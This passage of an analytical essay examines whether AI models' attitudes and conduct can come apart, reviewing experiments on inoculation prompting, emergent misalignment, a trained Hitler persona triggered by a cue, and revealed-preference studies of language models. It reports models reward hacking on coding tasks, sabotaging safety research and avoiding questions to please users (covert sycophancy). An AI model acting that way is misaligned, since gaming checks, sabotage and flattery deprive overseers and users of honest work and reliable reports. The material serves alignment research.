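Dubiński and colleagues ran the first test on models trained to write insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary prompts. When the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, even though the prompt also said that the answer would contain no deliberate errors. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to either prompt. The class prompt had little effect on GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time.

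They also trained GPT-4.1 on a few answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When later prompted without the instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler. With it, they did so almost every time, compared with 31% for models trained without any instruction. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often made them take on the Hitler persona. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) similarly found that a made-up word used as a cue often produced misalignment even when the prompt negated it. A tolerant attitude toward a behaviour would not explain why prompts that forbid it often produce it.

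*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) gives this account some further support. The prompts that best revived a suppressed behaviour put the model in internal states close to those the training prompt produced.

The evidence on the third test is divided. Riché and Warncke found that an irrelevant sentence, such as a fact about Venus or a description of a chess player, sometimes suppressed part of what a model had learned. But Tan and colleagues tried a placebo that closely resembled a working instruction without mentioning any flaw in the code, and it did not reduce misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, instructions that asked for the bad behaviour also worked better than placebos. The strongest reduced misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less. Some of the protection remained when the instruction was present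 during the test, which a cue alone would not explain.

For the fourth test, Riché and Warncke reworded the instruction thousands of times. With insecure code and reward hacking, this removed all or most of the protection. They used fairly small models and trained each version only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Both the content of the instruction and its presence as a cue seem to matter, but how much each contributed in Anthropic's experiment is unknown. Anthropic's models learned from their own answers and reasoned in writing before answering, and Dubiński and colleagues found that both features weaken cues. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. When the training prompt was restored, 11.6% of the model's answers were misaligned if it had learned from its own answers, and 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. Running all four tests on models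 trained by reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's were, would help decide between the accounts.

### An attitude that shows elsewhere

Suppose, as seems natural to infer, that permission made Anthropic's models treat cheating as allowed instead of wrong. The models cheated about as often either way, but those without permission were much more likely to sabotage safety research. A changed attitude toward cheating can then have a large effect on other behaviour without changing how often a model cheats, which counts against the strong versions of the necessity claim. The result still supports the weaker claim that a changed attitude must affect conduct somewhere. If an attitude is a broad pattern of dispositions, as Schwitzgebel holds, a tendency to sabotage research may even be part of the attitude toward cheating.

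Attitudes could have little effect on the cheating itself, because the training rewarded any program that passed. Once Jose and Stastny's models had learned how to cheat, they did so on almost every problem. A model would have ended up cheating nearly 100% of the time whatever its attitude to cheating, much as the woman in Kaiser's model turned off the lights almost every time whether her concern for the environment was 3 or 4.

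A fairer test would be a new task on which the model could cheat, with no reward for cheating and no mention of it in the prompt. Wichers and colleagues' model cheated less on such tasks, so a defender can say that its disposition to cheat had changed. Tan and colleagues' models kept their narrow faults without the training prompt, so they are better examples of unchanged behaviour. But that prompt described the assistant as evil and did not endorse cheating, so there is less reason to think the models' attitude toward cheating had changed.

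## Working out a language model's preferences from its choices

Researchers can count how often a model cheats, but they have to infer what it thinks of cheating. One way to avoid the inference is to deny that anything lies behind the choices. The economist Paul Samuelson took roughly this approach to shoppers in the 1930s and 1940s. Suppose apples cost £1 and pears £2, and a woman spends £10 on six apples and two pears. She could have bought two apples and four pears for the same money, so her purchase reveals a preference for the basket with more apples. If she later buys the second basket when she could still afford the first, her choices are inconsistent. An economist can identify her preference and check its consistency without asking her what she enjoys.

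In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) sums up the theory as the view that preferences are "just patterns in choice-behavior". On this view, a model that makes all the same choices as before still has all the same preferences, even if its self-descriptions have changed. This is attractive for language models because these descriptions are so easy to change.

Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, called the notion of revealed preference unclear and urged economists to abandon it. His main objection is that choices also depend on beliefs, so a choice reveals a preference only to someone who knows the chooser's beliefs. Chisholm and Geach had raised the same objection against behaviourism. Beck, who also rejects revealed preference theory, mentions another common objection, that preferences are supposed to cause choices and a pattern in the choices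 cannot cause them.

Suppose a model has to decide whether a patient is ill, and it treats a missed illness as c times as bad as a false alarm. If it thinks the chance of illness is p, it should diagnose illness when

p × c > 1 − p

Suppose a language model treats missing an illness as c times as bad as diagnosing one the patient doesn't have. If it assigns a 20% probability to the illness, it should make the diagnosis only if c is more than 4. If it assigns a 50% probability, it should do so if c is more than 1. The diagnosis alone therefore doesn't show whether the model puts a lot of weight on avoiding missed illnesses or assigns a high probability to this patient being ill.

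Berneman argues in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory* that choices would not reveal preferences even if we knew the chooser's beliefs, because preferences and beliefs together are not sufficient for a choice.

### Asking for the belief separately

Given Hausman's objection, one approach is to ask a model what it believes and what it would do, then work out which preferences would lead from those beliefs to those choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research did this with medical cases in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026). The models diagnosed each patient as ill or not ill, or deferred the decision, and separately gave the probability that the patient was ill. The researchers then found the relative penalties for false alarms, missed illnesses and deferrals that best explained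 each model's decisions.

They also asked each model what costs it would use. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the model's probabilities, gave the decision the model made.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs when the prompt included its own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
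| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The fitted costs had an advantage because they came from the same decisions they were used to explain. But two cost ratios can't fit every set of decisions, and for three of the four models the difference is large. The models tended to exaggerate how much worse they considered a missed illness than a false alarm.

The last column is harder to interpret. When the prompt repeated the models' own probabilities, the models became more decisive and the fitted penalty for deferring rose. Repeating the probabilities should have changed nothing if the models were already using them. Perhaps they had not been, or perhaps a number in the prompt made a firm diagnosis seem more appropriate.

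Supplying the correct probability had a similar effect. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much this would improve the decisions if only the model's beliefs changed. Their predictions correlated slightly negatively with the actual improvements (−0.26), but the correlation was 0.75 when they let the fitted costs change too. A prompt meant to change what a model believes can therefore also change what it appears to value.

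### The same choices from opposite preferences

To infer an agent's preferences from its choices, even an observer who knows all its beliefs has to assume something about how it decides. Suppose a chatbot can give an honest answer, a flattering one or none, and it answers honestly. Here are three possible explanations.

| Account | Reward for honest answer | Reward for flattery | Reward for no answer | Rule |
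|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 0 | Choose the highest reward |
| B | −5 | −2 | 0 | Choose the lowest reward |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | Answer honestly whatever the rewards |

Maximising a reward and minimising its negative lead to the same act in every situation, whatever the rewards. No new situation can therefore distinguish A from B, whereas a better offer can reveal that the vase owner has lost interest in the vase.

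Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. An agent's policy can be split in more than one way into a reward function and a planning algorithm, the rule that turns rewards into acts. They were concerned with programs that try to learn what people want by watching them, even though people often act against their own interests.

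Even if all the accounts predict the same behaviour, it matters which one is true as soon as someone tries to give the agent what it wants. If A is true and a helper believes the rewards in B, the helper will try to stop the chatbot answering, because giving no answer has the highest reward in B. The chatbot then gets 0 instead of 5. Preferences differ in this respect from physical theories. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about this result, says it doesn't matter which physical theory is true if the theories always agree in their predictions.

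Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest account doesn't solve the problem either. B is hardly more complicated than A, since it only adds some minus signs. A more general argument starts from the shortest complete description of what an agent does in every situation. Any account of the agent's rewards and its rule also implies what it does, so no account can be much shorter than that description. But we can turn the description into an account by adding that the agent gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly this, and that it maximises reward. The result is about as short as possible, and it treats every blunder as what the agent wanted. A true account would have to say which acts were mistakes, so it may well be longer.

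Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need further assumptions, which observation alone can't provide. For example, we might assume that an agent is more likely to choose an act it values more, which rules out B and C. This assumption is reasonable for people, who can often tell us when they have made a mistake, but less obviously right for a language model.

If an agent switched overnight from A to B, its rewards would be reversed and its whole policy would stay the same. But A and B seem to be two descriptions of the same attitudes, unless the numbers also affect something else, such as what the agent says or feels. This is because a number that an agent always makes as small as possible works like a cost, and a cost of −5 is better than a cost of 0. Without such an effect, the switch doesn't seem to be a counterexample to the necessity claim, although it might look like the most serious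 kind.

### Estimating preferences and errors together

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) make an assumption of this kind and estimate a model's preferences and its decision errors at the same time. They had Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B play three games for up to five rounds. The other player was a simple program whose rule was stated in the prompt. In each round, both players received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10.

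In the public goods game, the number is a player's contribution, which leaves that player with fewer tokens but usually increases the players' total. In the collective-risk game, both players may lose some of the tokens they kept if their combined contribution is too small. In the common-pool game, the players draw on a shared stock that can collapse. Most choices also help or harm the environment by an amount stated in the prompt.

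The researchers assume that a model values the result of a game as

[m × ((1 − a) × own tokens + a × partner's tokens) − q × gap + e × environment] / 10

The gap is the difference between the players' tokens. The weights m, q and e measure how much tokens, inequality and the environment count in the language model's preferences, and a is the share of the token weight that goes to the partner's tokens. The language model can also make errors. It may choose noisily, as in the Boltzmann model, where a higher β means less noise. It may also discount later rounds, look only one round ahead, tend to repeat its last choice, or sometimes pick at random.

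A simplified example shows how preferences and noise can be confused. Suppose a model that cares only about tokens plays a one-round public goods game in which it can give all 10 of its tokens or none. Each token it gives returns 0.6 to itself and 0.7 to its partner, so if it gives everything, it loses 4 tokens and its partner gains 7. The table shows how often two models would give everything in this game and in one with lower returns.

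| Returns to itself and partner | a = 0.4, β = 30 | a = 0.5, β = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.7 | 77% | 77% |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 18% | 60% |

Lowering the returns makes it possible to tell a less generous but more precise model from a more generous but noisier one, which the original game doesn't allow. Abels and colleagues therefore used 500 versions of each game, and repeated 100 of them ten times to see how much the choices varied.

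They compared the results with preferences elicited directly through fifteen tests, most adapted from economics. In these tests, a model might divide tokens between itself and a passive recipient, or decide how much to give to an environmental organisation. In the tests, models given no priorities in the prompt valued the recipient's tokens about as much as their own and gave the environment considerable weight. In the games, they gave almost no weight to their partner's tokens, and less weight to the environment than in the tests.

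Even in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than the preferences inferred from the tests predicted, so poor planning can't fully explain the difference. But the tests consisted of choices too, so this is not simply a conflict between what the models said and what they did. A prompt about rounds and earnings may suggest that the point is to win. Abels and colleagues described each game in only one way, so they could not check how much the wording mattered.

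They also gave the models 24 personas with different priorities, such as caring only about the environment. Across the three games, the weights the researchers estimated correlated with those the personas called for at 0.87 to 0.92. Han and colleagues' personas had much less effect on behaviour, but they described broad traits. The 24 personas told the models which of the outcomes at stake to value.

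The estimated weights did not always match the instructions closely. Models told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game but 0.42 in the common-pool game. Even so, estimates from one game usually predicted a model's choices in the others at least as accurately as the assumption that it followed its instructions perfectly.

Abels and colleagues admit that their method does not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making. Doubling all the weights and halving β leaves every choice probability the same. They fix the scale by requiring the sizes of m, q and e to add up to one, but this is a convention. If a model came to care twice as much about everything and chose half as precisely, their estimates would stay the same.

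Other explanations can also be hard to tell apart. A small contribution might mean that a model doesn't care about its partner, discounts later rounds or doesn't look ahead. Without strong evidence of errors, the method favours explanations based on preferences. It also assumes, without testing, that β isn't negative, which rules out an agent that seeks the lowest value.

### How the question affects the gap

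Several other studies report a gap between what models say they prefer and what they choose, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers ask. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) put 23 general questions to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then gave them related choices in specific scenarios. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It also chose to have a self-driving car hit one person to spare five pedestrians, but not when the car would have to hit two people.

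The rate at which GPT favoured a principle changed by an average of 37 percentage points between the general questions and the scenarios, and Gemini's changed by an average of 36. The researchers excluded Claude because it usually gave neutral answers to the general questions.

In some of these comparisons, the model's choice can differ from its general answer without going against a preference. Someone who accepts one death to save five people need not accept two. Another general question was whether people value looks over money in a partner, and in the scenarios the model had to choose a date as Peter or as Kate. The general answer is a belief about people, so a choice made as Kate that differs from it need not conflict with the model's own preferences.

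In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how the answer format affected 24 models. The models compared pairs of values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and then chose between actions in dilemmas that set such values against each other. The researchers ranked 16 values from each set of answers and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

When the models always had to pick a side, the agreement varied widely. When they could also answer "equal" or "depends" to the general comparisons, agreement rose for many of them. For one large Llama model, the correlation increased from about 0.2 to about 0.7. The researchers left neutral answers out of the ranking, so weak preferences no longer affected it. But when models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlations fell to around zero or below, and many models made so few definite choices that there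 was little to rank.

Forcing a model to answer can therefore make its choices seem to contradict a preference it never really had. But the 0.7 does not show that the model's values reliably guide its choices, because it excludes the general comparisons on which the model had no clear view. In a further test, the researchers put each model's ranking of values in the prompt before the dilemmas. This did not reliably bring the models' choices closer to their rankings, and it made the Claude models' choices agree with their rankings less.

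Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that Gu and colleagues used only hypothetical scenarios. In their own experiments, 20 models had to start the task they chose, as Gilg and colleagues' models did. In one experiment, each model chose between doing a certain number of items and doing twice as many. Among tasks with answers of the same length, models generally chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. The difference tended to be larger in more capable models.

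In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They tended to avoid questions whose askers would probably not welcome an honest answer. The effect was about 310 Elo points, so a model would choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about 86% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids displeasing the user by choosing a different question. This would be hard to notice in ordinary use, where a model rarely gets to choose its question.

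A person who chooses to sort 160 words has to spend a dull half hour on it, but it isn't clear that sorting is unpleasant for a model. Wang and colleagues don't claim that it is. They use "preference" to mean a disposition to choose, so, as in Samuelson's theory, no experiment could show a model preferring one option while being disposed to choose another.

### A model with five terms

An observer who wants to leave open whether attitude and conduct can separate needs a model of the agent with at least five terms.

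- **Evaluation:** how much the agent values each outcome.
- **Report:** what it says it values.
- **Belief:** how likely it thinks each outcome is after each act.
- **Decision rule:** how it gets from evaluations and beliefs to an act, including noise and habit.
- **Opportunity:** which acts are open to it.

The agent's behaviour depends on its evaluation, beliefs, decision rule and opportunities. Its report may reflect its evaluation, its training in what to say, or both.

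Suppose a company uses a language model to book business trips. Developers fine-tune it on articles about climate change, and it starts saying that emissions matter a great deal, but it keeps booking flights. A typical flight takes two hours and adds 200 kg of emissions, while the train takes five hours and adds 20 kg. Let each hour count as −1, and each 100 kg of emissions as −e. The two options are then worth

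flight = −2 − 2e

train = −5 − 0.2e

The train is better if e is more than about 1.7, and e was 0 before the fine-tuning. Each of the five terms could explain why the model still books flights, and we would need a different experiment to test each one.

| Possible explanation | Experiment | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Report: only its words have changed, and e is still 0 | Train another copy to say that emissions don't matter, and run the experiments below on both | Both copies make the same bookings |
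| Evaluation: e has risen, but only to 1 | Offer faster trains | It switches when the train takes under 3.8 hours, while the original model switches only under 2 |
| Belief: e is 3, but it thinks the plane will fly anyway | Give it and the original model evidence that bookings affect emissions | It switches to the train, and the original model doesn't |
| Decision rule: e is 3, but it repeats familiar bookings | Have it book the same trips through an unfamiliar system | It switches to the train |
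| Opportunity: e is 3, but its booking tool lists no trains | Add trains to the list | It switches to the train |

The original model is an important comparison in the belief experiment because evidence about emissions might do more than correct a belief. Yamin and colleagues found that giving a model a probability also changed how it seemed to value outcomes. If the original model also switches to the train, the evidence may have worked as a hint about what the company wants.

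Researchers can also miss a real change in evaluation if they vary only one thing at a time. Suppose e is 3, but the model thinks its bookings make no difference and its tool lists no trains. The model would switch to trains only if the researchers both corrected the belief and added trains to the list. They should therefore try the changes together before concluding that the fine-tuning affected only what the model says.
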